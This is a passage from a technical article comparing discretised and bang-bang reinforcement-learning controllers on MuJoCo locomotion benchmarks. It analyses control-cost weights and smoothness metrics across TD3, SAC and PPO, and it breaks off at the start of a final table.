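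A sum of this kind cannot represent every preference. Suppose the reward is +1 when two motors push in the same direction and -1 when they push in opposite directions. For any sum of separate terms, the values of (+,+) and (-,-) must add up to the same total as those of (+,-) and (-,+). Here the totals are 2 and -2, so no such sum fits. In a one-step game like this, DecQN could not reliably find a good pair of actions when the penalty for a mismatch was high. It did solve the game when the two actions accelerated a point mass over many steps, because both value functions received the mass's direction of motion as input.

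The sum suits torques better than the game suggests. When actions are not penalized, the maximum principle implies that an action's value over a short control step is a sum of separate terms, σ₁a₁ + σ₂a₂ + …, plus small corrections. The 2022 paper contains a similar argument for rewards and dynamics that are linear in the action, although its assumptions are strong.

DecQN learned from state inputs using only the actions -1, 0 and 1, on tasks from the Control Suite and robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, MetaWorld. With ten seeds and one set of hyperparameters, it was competitive with, and sometimes better than, D4PG and DMPO (a version of MPO whose critic predicts a distribution of returns) on tasks that included the humanoid and the dog. In a smaller comparison, SAC did better than DecQN on the humanoid but failed to learn on the dog.

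These results are for bang-off-bang control, which includes a zero action that lets a motor rest, although the paper often describes the method as bang-bang. Only the experiments with image inputs used just the two extreme actions. In those experiments, DecQN was competitive on several tasks but lost some performance on the humanoid, though its best runs there were still competitive.

Two further experiments suggest that extreme actions are often sufficient but have no particular advantage. DecQN was also highly competitive with 21 levels per actuator, so including intermediate torques made little difference. Seyde and colleagues used 31 levels when they trained a simulated four-legged robot whose actions were target joint angles. An extreme target angle directs a joint to the end of its range, which walking rarely requires, so the preference for extreme torques need not carry over to target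 angles.

### A comparison from October 2026

Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, reran several of these methods on eight Control Suite tasks, including four walking or running tasks and one hopping task. They tested Bernoulli versions of PPO and MPO but no Gaussian policy, so their results can show how two actions compare with finer grids but not with a continuous range.

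The paper's own method, SGQN, uses the same kind of factored critic as DecQN. It starts with the action levels -1, 0 and 1. During training, it adds levels next to those the critic rates highly, up to nine in total, and removes those with low ratings. GQN (Growing Q-Networks) grows from two levels to nine by adding them evenly across the range. CQN (Coarse-to-Fine Q-Networks) chooses one of five intervals, divides it into five, and repeats this once more. CQN learned from images in these runs, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

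Each run lasted a million steps. The table gives the mean return over the last 100 training episodes, with the standard deviation across seeds. Most entries use seven seeds, and those marked with an asterisk use six.

| Task | SGQN | Earlier SGQN, no removal | GQN | DecQN | CQN | Bang-bang PPO | Bang-bang MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 788 ± 37 | 741 ± 42 | 603 ± 14 | 172 ± 18 | 179 ± 10* | 515 ± 97* | 648 ± 244* |
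| Fish Swim | 715 ± 17 | 662 ± 51 | 561 ± 19 | 80 ± 4 | 79 ± 7 | 193 ± 123 | 485 ± 136 |
| Hopper Hop | 257 ± 11 | 63 ± 76 | 174 ± 55 | 1 ± 0 | 10 ± 4 | 27 ± 31 | 203 ± 30 |
| Quadruped Walk | 924 ± 10 | 901 ± 15* | 739 ± 208 | 168 ± 30 | 179 ± 23* | 396 ± 197 | 812 ± 199 |
| Reacher Easy | 962 ± 12 | 967 ± 6 | 966 ± 4 | 182 ± 89 | 168 ± 61 | 754 ± 46* | 959 ± 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 951 ± 16 | 924 ± 67 | 953 ± 4 | 9 ± 2 | 11 ± 7 | no data | 943 ± 17 |
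| Walker Run | 713 ± 13 | 710 ± 22 | 585 ± 11 | 119 ± 8 | 144 ± 18 | 258 ± 49 | 738 ± 5 |
| Walker Walk | 957 ± 3 | 941 ± 5 | 948 ± 2 | 389 ± 93 | 413 ± 49 | 548 ± 186 | 967 ± 2 |

In this table, the learning algorithm matters far more than the number of action levels. Bang-bang MPO has the highest score on both Walker tasks, ahead of methods that could use up to nine levels. It is well behind SGQN on Cheetah Run and Fish Swim, and its results vary a lot between seeds on Cheetah Run and Quadruped Walk. Bang-bang PPO has the same two actions but does much worse than bang-bang MPO on every task where it has data, scoring 258 against 738 on Walker Run.

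DecQN's low scores in the rerun seem more likely to come from a fault or an unsuitable setting than from a limit of its three-level action set, but Nooranbakht and colleagues did not investigate. DecQN was competitive on several of the same tasks in 2022, though with longer training on most of them. In the rerun, GQN updated its network as rarely as DecQN and explored in the same way, yet it scored 953 on Reacher Hard, where DecQN scored 9. Bang-bang MPO, which has fewer actions than DecQN, scored 943 on that task.

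SGQN's lead over GQN is also hard to interpret. SGQN updated its network once per environment step and GQN once every eight steps, so SGQN trained much more on the same amount of experience. SGQN also reduced its random exploration from 10% to 1%, while GQN stayed at 10%, and random actions lower scores measured during training. The two methods also had different networks, replay settings, starting grids and growth schedules, and set the values of new levels differently. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not control for these differences and do not attribute the lead to any one of them.

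They tested whether the adaptive grid was responsible and found that it was not. SGQN adds neighbours to every level whose average value exceeds 85% of the best level's. But the averages for the nine levels typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9%, so every level qualified and the grid grew evenly in all runs. When they replaced this rule with even growth, 19 of 20 runs gave the same return, rounded to the nearest point. When they turned off the removal of levels, the mean return changed by at most 1.1%.

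The small differences do not mean that all torques are equally good, because SGQN averages each level's value over many states. If +1 is best in half of the states and -1 in the other half, the two averages can be identical even though the choice matters in every state. Nooranbakht and colleagues offer a related explanation, that differences between states are much larger than differences between actions.

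Starting with few levels helped. When all nine levels were available from the start, the mean return fell from 927 to 818 on Quadruped Walk and from 713 to 684 on Walker Run, because a few seeds did badly. This fits the idea that coarse actions make exploration easier. But no SGQN run used a fixed set of three levels, so it remains unclear whether adding levels later helped. Changing how actions were chosen had a larger effect. Picking each level with a probability based on its value lowered returns by 23% to 100%.

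### The Gymnasium tasks

The two-valued results above all come from the Control Suite. Studies on the Gymnasium tasks have also limited the set of actions, but with more levels. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (Tang and Agrawal, 2019) trained PPO and related algorithms on the OpenAI Gym versions with 7, 11 or 15 evenly spaced levels per motor. The next table gives the PPO returns after 10 million steps. The "ordinal" policy has the same levels, but its network also encodes their order, so 0.8 counts as closer to 1 than to -1.

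| Task | Gaussian | Discrete | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3500 ± 360 | 3390 ± 190 | 4249 ± 239 |
| Ant | 4445 ± 194 | 3256 ± 778 | 3690 ± 557 |
| HalfCheetah | 1598 ± 23 | 4824 ± 199 | 3477 ± 1497 |
| Humanoid | 3905 ± 502 | 5119 ± 151 | 6018 ± 403 |

The discrete and ordinal columns use the best of the three grid sizes for each task, which gives them some advantage. The HalfCheetah row also seems inconsistent with Tang and Agrawal's description of their learning curves, in which the discrete and Gaussian policies learned at comparable rates. The gains on the humanoid are more convincing because they also appear in other versions of the task.

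Tang and Agrawal found that 7 to 15 levels worked best, and they attribute the worse performance with fewer levels to control that is too coarse. This is a reason to doubt that the Control Suite results would carry over to the Gymnasium tasks. However, Tang and Agrawal used PPO and related algorithms, and bang-bang PPO was also much weaker than bang-bang MPO in the 2026 comparison, so the choice of algorithm may explain part of the loss.

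Discrete policies may also do well for reasons unrelated to extreme actions. A Gaussian has only one peak, but a discrete policy can keep favoring two separate actions while it learns, which can help when a hard push in either direction works and a gentle one does not. In Tang and Agrawal's one-step test with two peaks in the reward, four of five Gaussian policies got stuck at a suboptimal solution, while all five discrete policies earned the optimal reward by splitting their choices between the peaks. *Discrete Action On-Policy Learning with Action-Value Critic* (Yue, Tang and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues from Gym experiments that discrete actions can help exploration and lead to better local optima.

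Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RN-D*, point to the training signal instead. They trained PPO on five Gym locomotion tasks with 41 action levels per motor, and their discrete policy beat a Gaussian policy with the same network, most clearly on Ant and Humanoid. When they kept the same 41 levels but used their weighted average as the mean of a Gaussian, most of the gain disappeared.

Their explanation concerns noise in the policy updates. In a simplified one-step problem where every action earns the same return R, the mean squared size of the update signal is R²/σ² per motor for a Gaussian policy with spread σ. This signal becomes noisier as the policy becomes more certain, reaching 100R² at σ = 0.1. For a discrete policy with K levels, the mean squared size is at most R²(1 − 1/K), which would be R²/2 for a Bernoulli policy (K = 2). The two formulas measure changes in different network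 outputs, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but only the Gaussian's grows without limit. In a separate test with 11 to 1001 levels, Bian and colleagues found that returns often held steady up to about 101 levels and declined with finer grids.

None of the studies discussed here reports results for a two-valued policy on Gymnasium's Hopper, HalfCheetah or Ant. Those results could differ from the ones on the Control Suite, because HalfCheetah's reward keeps increasing with speed and includes a penalty for large actions, which is at its maximum at every step for a policy limited to the two extremes.

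## What benchmark rewards charge for rough control

How much reward a policy loses by using extreme actions depends on the size of the action penalty relative to the reward for running. In Gymnasium, that ratio varies enormously between tasks. Most of the Control Suite's locomotion tasks have no action penalty. Neither collection penalizes a policy for changing its action from one step to the next.

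### Control costs in Gymnasium

Gymnasium's control cost is a weight w times the sum of the squared action components. With n motors and actions limited to between −b and b, it is at most w × n × b² per step, which for HalfCheetah is 0.1 × 6 × 1² = 0.6. The next table gives this maximum for six tasks, using the documented version 5 defaults.

| Task | Weight | Motors | Bound | Control step (s) | Maximum cost per step | Reward per step, for comparison |
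|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Ant | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 6 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 17 | 0.4 | 0.015 | 0.272 | 6.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.001 | 6 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 4.2 |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 3 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 0.0001 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | no figure |

The last column is only a rough guide because it mixes several kinds of figure. For Ant and Hopper, it uses official reward thresholds, which are the returns that count as a good solution. The threshold for Ant is 6000 in the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of these tasks in parallel, and for Hopper it is 3800. The Humanoid and Walker2d figures are the best PPO returns that Tang and Agrawal reported for older versions of the tasks. The HalfCheetah figure assumes a return of 10,000. All are divided by the 1000 steps of a full episode.

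A HalfCheetah policy that runs all six motors at full torque loses 600 points per episode to the control penalty. If its return is 10,000, its speed reward was 10,600, and the penalty removed about 6% of that. Halving every torque would recover 450 points, the same as the reward for running 0.45 m/s faster, so full torque gives a higher return than half torque whenever it adds more than 0.45 m/s. The penalty has a much larger effect early in training, when a cheetah that has only learned to move at 0.5 m/s would have a negative return at full torque.

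Ant is the one task here with a substantial control penalty. *Ant*, from Gymnasium's maintainer, the Farama Foundation, lists a weight of 0.5, so full torque on all eight motors loses 4 points per step, or 4000 per episode. The ant earns 1 point per step for keeping its torso between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground, plus 1 point for each metre per second of forward speed. At full torque, it has to run at 4 m/s to match the score of an ant that stands still. To earn 6 points per step, it would need to run at about 9 m/s at full torque but only 6 m/s at half torque. A bang-bang policy cannot reduce this penalty, so good results for such policies on other tasks are weak evidence of how they would perform on Ant.

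Ant also has a contact cost, but its effect on hard landings is limited because the software clips each component of the contact forces to the range from -1 to 1 before squaring it. With 78 components and a weight of 0.0005, the contact cost is at most 0.039 per step. Once a component reaches the limit, a harder impact doesn't increase its penalty.

Gymnasium's Humanoid gives its control penalty the same weight as HalfCheetah and has almost three times as many motors, yet its maximum penalty is less than half as large. This is because the humanoid's actions are limited to ±0.4 and the penalty squares them, so each motor adds at most 0.16 before weighting. The humanoid also earns 5 points per step for staying up, and the maximum penalty is about 5% of that bonus.

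The remaining tasks barely penalize large actions. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* gives the control penalty a weight of 0.001, so a fully saturated policy loses 6 points over a full episode. Hopper has the same weight and half as many motors, so it loses 3. Falling loses far more reward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* ends the episode if the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, and a hopper that earns 3.8 points per step and falls 100 steps early loses 380 points. The policy therefore has a strong reason to avoid unstable control but almost none to avoid large torques. In the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer*, the maximum penalty is 0.2 points per episode, while swimming at one centimetre per second earns 10.

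These differences also affect when saturation is optimal, because the switching function has to reach 2w, which is 1 for Ant and 0.002 for Walker2d.

The designers of a new task have to choose the weight themselves. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises starting with a weight of 0 for prototyping and increasing it as needed. Its example puts a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal B into the Ant task with a weight of 0.001, 500 times smaller than Ant's default. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with penalties on oscillation. The policy may do very little if the weight is too large, or ignore the penalty if it is too small.

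### Rewards in the Control Suite

Of the five locomotion tasks that Seyde and colleagues used for training, only Humanoid Walk has an action penalty. The rewards for Cheetah Run, Walker Walk, Quadruped Run and Dog Walk depend only on the state, so a policy can run every motor at full torque for the whole episode without directly losing reward.

Humanoid Walk multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the actions, instead of subtracting a cost. This factor also appears in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which adapts the Control Suite's humanoid tasks to another simulator. The code computes 1 − a² for each motor, averages the results to get m, and multiplies the reward by (4 + m)/5. This simplifies to

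factor = 1 − (mean of a²)/5

The factor is 1 with no torque, 0.95 at half torque and 0.8 at full torque. A humanoid that walked perfectly at full torque throughout would still score 800 out of 1000. If it ran five of its 21 motors at full torque and left the others idle, it would lose less than 5% of its score.

Multiplying the reward by a control term affects exploration differently from subtracting a control penalty. With multiplication, a humanoid that has not learned to stand loses almost nothing by trying large torques, because it has almost no reward to lose. In their sparse-reward experiments, Seyde and colleagues subtracted a penalty that applied before the policy had found any reward, and their Gaussian policies learned to keep still.

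Small changes to such a formula can greatly change the penalty. ManiSkill's walking task averages the product with a constant 1, so full torque lowers the reward by at most 10% instead of 20%. Its running task drops the product and uses the same bonus, speed weight and control-cost weight as Gymnasium's Humanoid, then scales the total by 0.1. With 21 motors and an action bound of 1, the control cost before scaling could reach 2.1, nearly eight times Gymnasium's maximum of 0.272.

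The other parts of the humanoid's walking reward stop increasing at fixed thresholds. In ManiSkill's version, they reach their maximum when the head is at least 1.4 metres high, the torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical and the body moves at 1 m/s or more. Within these limits, the humanoid can sway, bounce or change speed without affecting the state-based part of its reward.

Capping the rewarded speed also makes it hard to tell from the score how much effort a policy uses. The Control Suite's cheetah reward stops rising at 10 m/s, and the walker and quadruped tasks have target speeds too. If half torque is enough to hold the target speed, full torque cannot raise the reward further, although it may help the body reach that speed sooner. Suppose a humanoid accelerates steadily to 1 m/s and its reward rises in proportion to speed. At 40 control steps per second, reaching the target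 in half a second instead of one second adds about 10 points to a score out of 1000. HalfCheetah has no cap, so extra torque keeps raising the reward as long as the gain from added speed exceeds the added control penalty.

### Why return barely registers jitter

As the artificial traces showed, a squared control cost is the same for a steady +1, a slow reversal and a reversal at every step. More generally, reordering actions never changes the control cost. Jitter can affect the rest of the return only through the body's motion.

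A body's mass smooths out fast changes in force. Suppose a force of 1 N pushes a 1 kg mass back and forth on a frictionless track, reversing every h seconds. The mass's velocity changes by h metres per second in each interval. If it swings between −h/2 and +h/2, the mass moves forwards for h seconds at an average of h/4 metres per second, so it covers h²/4 metres before it turns back.

| Time between reversals (s) | Average squared force | Range of speed (m/s) | Range of position (mm) |
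|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 250 |

Reversing the force 100 times as often reduces the movement by a factor of 10,000, while the squared force stays the same. (If the mass starts from rest, it also drifts steadily at h/2 metres per second, which is 5 mm per second in the top row.)

Gymnasium's forward reward makes such movements even less visible. At each step, it equals the distance moved forward divided by the step's duration. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate positions cancel, so the total depends only on the distance between the start and the end. On HalfCheetah, each metre is worth 20 points, so 10,000 points for speed means 500 metres in 50 seconds. Shaking back and forth over 0.625 mm along the way would change the body's final position by at most that amount, which is worth about 0.01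 points.

Adding jitter to a moderate torque increases the control cost. If a policy alternately adds and subtracts 0.1 from a steady action a, without exceeding the bounds, the average squared action rises from a² to a² + 0.01. With this jitter on every motor, HalfCheetah loses 6 points per episode, Ant loses 40 and Walker2d loses 0.06. In Tang and Agrawal's experiments, the discrete PPO policy's return on HalfCheetah was 4824 ± 199, so a 6-point difference would be too small to notice in a table like theirs.

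The unit mass understates how far a light limb with a strong motor can move. If full torque accelerates a foot at 100 m/s² and the command reverses at every HalfCheetah control step, the same calculation has the foot moving over a range of about 62 mm. That could easily spoil a stride and lower the return. With Walker2d's control step of 0.008 seconds, the range would be only 1.6 mm. Walker2d and Hopper therefore have both a very low control cost and a control loop fast enough for the body to smooth out most of the jitter.

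### Is rough control specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without doing what its designers wanted. Rough control is a borderline case because the simulated body does run, as intended. People object to how it uses its motors, which the reward largely leaves out.

One view is that extreme actions are the correct solution to an incomplete objective. Seyde and colleagues support it with optimal control theory, in which extreme actions can be optimal even with exact physics and perfect optimisation. The same argument plausibly applies to HalfCheetah, whose reward rises with speed and includes only a small penalty for torque. On this view, the designer left something out of the objective, and a policy that used gentler torques would be worse at the stated task.

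Humanoid Walk is the best counterexample. The 20% limit on the loss is low enough that some saturation could be optimal, but the reward alone does not explain why different joints saturated under different random seeds.

This view also has less to offer on jitter, since an optimal policy may use extreme forces without switching often.

Christmann and colleagues describe oscillation as part of a broader tendency to exploit the reward. They say that agents without constraints commonly learn behaviour that maximises reward "to the detriment of everything else". A policy has plenty of opportunity to do this in a benchmark. In HalfCheetah, for example, the motors can switch from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other between two control steps, with no heating or wear. If a gait depends on reversals that a physical motor could not produce, part of its score comes from the simulator's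 simplifications.

Jitter only counts as exploitation in this sense, though, if it increases the reward. The small alternation on HalfCheetah loses 6 points and gains no distance in the ideal case, so a policy that exploited the reward well would eliminate it. Large torques do not require a simulator flaw either. Fast commands could still help during contact with the ground, for instance by changing how a foot slips, but we cannot tell from the reward formulas whether trained policies benefit from this.

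Christmann and colleagues also mention that a low-pass filter between the policy and the motors can make the policy's raw outputs oscillate even more. It is unclear whether this oscillation helps. The policy may be exaggerating its commands to get the torque it needs through the filter, which would make the fast changes useful. But the filter also weakens the effect of fast changes on the body, so suppressing them improves the reward even less, and they could persist even if they don't help.

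The reward may also leave the action undetermined, so that the learning process determines it instead. This is exactly true when the maximum principle does not favor any action, and approximately true when different commands produce almost the same return. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) attributes extreme outputs to errors in the estimated values that guide training, and jitter to policies that react too strongly to small changes in their inputs. On this account, learning produces rough control, and the reward only fails to correct it. This fits small jitter on Walker2d well, because the control cost of 0.06 points per episode is far too small to stand out from estimation errors.

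Indifference between torques explains saturation less well. If the reward favored no torque over another, a policy's actions could lie anywhere in the range, but Seyde and colleagues' Gaussian policies output mostly extremes on the Walker and Quadruped tasks. Indifference alone cannot explain this. Either extreme torques had some advantage, such as reaching the target speed sooner, or the learning algorithm pushed the actions towards the bounds. In Cartpole Swingup, where the reward penalizes actions, the same kind of policy balanced the pole with commands near zero, which shows that such a penalty can determine the actions.

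The reward formulas therefore support different explanations for large actions and for jitter. Large torques are plausibly optimal on HalfCheetah, where running faster always earns more reward, but much less clearly so on Ant or on tasks with a modest target speed. The reward mostly doesn't determine whether a policy makes small, fast changes in its actions, and there is little reason to call these changes exploitation unless they improve the gait. If a policy needs extreme torques to run fast, limiting them should slow it down. Smoothing its actions should barely reduce return if the jitter is only a by-product of learning.

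## Measured smoothness of trained policies, by algorithm

Jitter barely affects return, so researchers have to measure roughness from a policy's recorded actions. They usually reduce an episode of actions to a single number, but they use several different metrics to do this, and these can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

### Measures of size, change and frequency

The mean squared action, the average of a² over all steps and motors, is a typical control cost without its weight.

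The mean step-to-step change is the average of |aₜ₊₁ − aₜ|, where aₜ is the action at step t. It is 0 for any constant command, including full torque, and 2 for a command that jumps from one bound to the other at every step. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2021), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used a squared version called the continuity cost:

C = 100 × average of ((aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)/Δ)²

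Δ is the width of the permitted range, which is 2 for actions between −1 and 1. The cost runs from 0 for a constant command to 100 for a full reversal at every step.

Other measures use frequencies. A Fourier transform expresses a recorded signal as a sum of sine waves, each with its own frequency and amplitude. The share of action energy above a cut-off frequency is the sum of squared amplitudes above the cut-off, divided by the sum over all frequencies. "Energy" here refers to these squared amplitudes, not to the electricity a motor uses.

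Most published comparisons use Sm, which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Earlier work had looked for unusually high peaks in the frequency spectrum. Mysore and colleagues found that the commands of neural-network policies often had no distinct peak, only moderate amplitudes at many frequencies, so they included every frequency in the score:

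Sm = (2/(n·f_s)) · Σ Mᵢfᵢ

- n is the number of frequency components in the spectrum.
- fᵢ is the frequency of component i, and Mᵢ is its amplitude.
- f_s is the sampling frequency, which here is the control frequency.
- Σ adds up the products for all n components.

A recording cannot resolve frequencies above f_s/2, so fᵢ divided by f_s/2 is a fraction between 0 and 1. Sm is the average of each frequency's amplitude times this fraction. Mysore and colleagues describe Sm as a weighted mean frequency, but the formula does not divide by the total amplitude. Doubling every action therefore doubles Sm, even though the frequencies stay the same.

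### Four test signals

The next table gives these measures for four artificial single-motor signals, each lasting 1000 steps at 20 Hz. The amplitudes are in the units of the action.

| Signal | Mean squared action | Mean change per step | Continuity cost | Energy above 5 Hz | Sm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, amplitude 1, 1 Hz | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0% | 0.0002 |
| Sine, amplitude 0.11, 9 Hz | 0.006 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.0002 |
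| Sine, amplitude 1, 9 Hz | 0.5 | 1.26 | 49 | 100% | 0.0018 |
| +0.1 or −0.1 at random | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.0028 |

The slow sine sweeps through the whole torque range once a second, while the fast one is a small tremor around zero. They have almost the same Sm because their products of amplitude and frequency are nearly equal (1 × 1 and 0.11 × 9). Sm alone therefore does not distinguish slow, large swings from fast, small ones. The energy share separates these two signals completely, but it ignores amplitude, so a policy whose only action is a barely perceptible tremor scores 100%.

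The random signal has the smallest mean change in the table but the highest Sm, well above that of a 9 Hz oscillation at full torque. This is because Sm adds up amplitudes, not squared amplitudes. Spreading a fixed amount of energy evenly over k frequencies multiplies the sum of the amplitudes by √k, and the random signal has about 500 frequencies, while a sine has one. Sm is therefore much more sensitive to irregular jitter than to regular oscillation, although the oscillation may be harder on a gearbox.

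Sm also cannot detect saturation when the command is steady, since constant full torque scores 0. The published tables that compare algorithms by Sm do not list the mean squared action next to it. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) states that policies with squashed outputs rarely reach the action bounds in practice, but gives no measurement of this. Seyde and colleagues' histograms show mostly extreme actions for MPO on several Control Suite tasks, so the claim needs checking for each algorithm and task.

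### Why scores from different studies do not compare

Mysore and colleagues warn that comparing Sm between different control problems is not necessarily meaningful, and control frequency is one reason. Christmann and colleagues, however, write that a good value of Sm depends on the environment but not on the control frequency. This is true of patterns defined in control steps. A command that flips at every step has the same score at 20 Hz as at 125 Hz, because in both cases it oscillates at the highest frequency the recording can resolve.

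The same physical motion gets different smoothness scores at different control rates. If a leg swings twice a second, its 2 Hz motion is at 20% of the highest resolvable frequency on Ant (which runs at 20 Hz), but at 3.2% on Hopper and Walker2d (which run at 125 Hz). In episodes with the same number of steps, the swing therefore scores about six times as high on Ant, even though it contains no jitter.

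Researchers also seem to scale the amplitudes differently. If Mᵢ is in the units of the action, no command between −1 and 1 can score above about 0.04 over 1000 steps. Mysore and colleagues' scores on Ant, between 0.003 and 0.009, are within this limit. Lee and colleagues' score for TD3 on the same body is 2.04, about fifty times the limit. Lee and colleagues probably used an unscaled Fourier transform, whose outputs grow with the number of samples. The gap between the scores is therefore not evidence that policies became hundreds of times rougher between 2020 and 2026.

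Episode length also affects Sm. For random jitter of fixed size, a longer episode lowers Sm when the amplitudes are in action units and raises it when they come from an unscaled transform. A policy that falls early can therefore score differently from one that jitters just as much but stays up.

Tasks that sound similar can have very different smoothness scores. Christmann and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to follow a commanded velocity, and measured an Sm of 0.40 ± 0.01. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) reports 3.50 ± 0.29 for PPO when the four-legged ANYmal followed a commanded velocity on rough ground. The robots, terrain, rewards and simulators differed, so the ninefold gap is weak evidence about PPO itself.

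### Sampled actions and mean actions

After training, a Gaussian policy can keep sampling its actions or always use the mean. Sampling adds independent noise at every step, the kind of variation that raises Sm most. With amplitudes in action units, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an Sm of about 0.0056 even if the mean action never changes, which is close to Mysore and colleagues' score of 0.0061 for PPO on Ant. A comparison between PPO with sampled actions and TD3 without exploration noise could therefore mainly measure the effect of sampling.

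*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) avoided this problem by evaluating deterministic actions, which for SAC are the squashed means. It followed Lee and colleagues' code and protocol. Christmann and colleagues do not specify whether their PPO scores come from sampled or mean actions.

Deterministic evaluation also does not measure the jitter a robot would undergo during training. Raffin and colleagues addressed this jitter with generalised state-dependent exploration, which Ko and colleagues describe as producing exploration noise that is correlated in time. For a constant mean action, if the noise has standard deviation s and successive values have correlation ρ, the average squared change per step is 2s²(1 − ρ). With s = 0.3, independent noise gives a continuity cost of 4.5, while a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.45 without changing the size of the noise. But a policy that explores smoothly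 may still have learned a mean action that jitters.

### TD3 and SAC on three walking tasks

The best comparison of TD3 and SAC comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained both on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d as baselines for their own method of making policies smoother. They trained each unmodified algorithm with five random seeds. The next table shows only these baselines, with standard deviations across seeds.

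| Task | TD3 return | SAC return | TD3 Sm | SAC Sm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4299 ± 1499 | 5276 ± 1029 | 2.04 ± 0.40 | 1.94 ± 0.29 |
| Hopper | 3056 ± 888 | 3481 ± 98 | 2.72 ± 0.48 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 4834 ± 423 | 4907 ± 283 | 1.99 ± 0.21 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |

On Walker2d, TD3 and SAC differ in return by only 73 points, far less than the spread between seeds. TD3's Sm is 2.7 times as high as SAC's, and that gap is several times the spread in Sm between seeds. Someone who chose between these policies by return alone might therefore pick the much rougher one.

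On Hopper the ratio is 3.5. TD3's return is lower there on average but varies a lot between seeds, so the scores do not show that the roughness reduced the return.

Ko and colleagues retrained the same baselines, also with five seeds, and evaluated each for ten episodes. Their Sm scores were 3.06 for TD3 and 0.71 for SAC on Hopper, and 1.94 and 0.75 on Walker2d. On Hopper, TD3 had the higher return this time, 3604 against 3059, but the large gap in smoothness remained. These results are good evidence that the gap is not an accident of a few seeds, but weaker evidence that it would appear in other implementations, because both studies used the same codebase.

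On Ant, by contrast, TD3 and SAC have almost the same Sm in both studies (2.04 and 1.94 in each, after rounding), and in Lee and colleagues' results the difference is much smaller than the spread. This may be partly because the control frequency is only 20 Hz, so the ordinary movement of the legs takes up a larger fraction of the spectrum and adds more to the score, which makes a given difference in jitter harder to see. Mysore and colleagues similarly suggest that Ant's dynamics limit how much smoother a policy can become.

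All the policies in these comparisons trained for one million steps, and their networks use the same smooth activation function, SiLU, but the networks differ in size. TD3's have hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and SAC's have two of 256. Neither study trained the two algorithms with identical networks, so it is unclear how much the size difference matters. SAC's low scores were measured on its mean action, so a SAC policy that kept sampling on a robot would be rougher than the table suggests.

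### PPO

PPO is harder to place because its baselines often learned much less. Kwak and Hwang trained PPO and SAC on the same three tasks.

| Task | PPO return | SAC return | PPO Sm | SAC Sm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1434 ± 634 | 4239 ± 1552 | 1.50 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 0.48 |
| Hopper | 2902 ± 929 | 3349 ± 385 | 1.71 ± 0.52 | 0.86 ± 0.06 |
| Walker2d | 2654 ± 1127 | 4476 ± 392 | 1.76 ± 0.51 | 0.82 ± 0.13 |

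On Hopper and Walker2d, PPO's Sm is about twice SAC's, and its scores vary more. PPO's Walker2d policies also get only about 60% of SAC's return, so the comparison there is partly between good and mediocre walkers. The Hopper result is more informative because the returns are closer.

On Ant, PPO has a slightly lower Sm than SAC but earns only a third of the return. An ant that stands still for a full episode earns about 1000 points, so PPO's average of 1434 suggests little running.

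Christmann and colleagues' Ant result has the same problem to a greater degree. They trained PPO for 400,000 steps with nine seeds and evaluated each policy over 1000 episodes. The mean Sm was 1.94 ± 0.57, but the mean return was only 833 ± 110, less than an ant would earn by standing still. The evaluation was large enough to measure these policies well, but they were at an early stage of training, so their Sm should not be taken to represent a fully trained PPO gait. Tang and Agrawal's Gaussian PPO policy, trained 25 times as long on an older version of Ant, reached a return of 4445.

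None of these three 2026 studies includes both PPO and TD3, but all three include SAC, so PPO and TD3 can be compared indirectly. On Hopper, PPO's Sm is 2.0 times SAC's in Kwak and Hwang's results, while TD3's is 3.5 times SAC's in Lee and colleagues' results and 4.3 times in Ko and colleagues'. On Walker2d, the ratios are 2.1, 2.7 and 2.6. This suggests that TD3 is the roughest of the three algorithms on both tasks and SAC the smoothest. The indirect comparison is reasonable because Lee and colleagues built on Kwak and Hwang's code and the two sets of SAC scores differ by only about 10%. It is still weaker than a direct comparison, particularly on Walker2d, where PPO's return is much lower.

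### Does the ranking hold on other tasks?

Mysore and colleagues compared PPO, TD3, SAC and DDPG directly, training 11 agents per algorithm on each of four OpenAI Gym tasks. Only one task, Ant, involves walking. In the others, the agent swings up and balances a pendulum, lands a spacecraft (LunarLander) or moves a two-joint arm to a target (Reacher). The next table lists Sm multiplied by 1000, again for the ordinary algorithms only.

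| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
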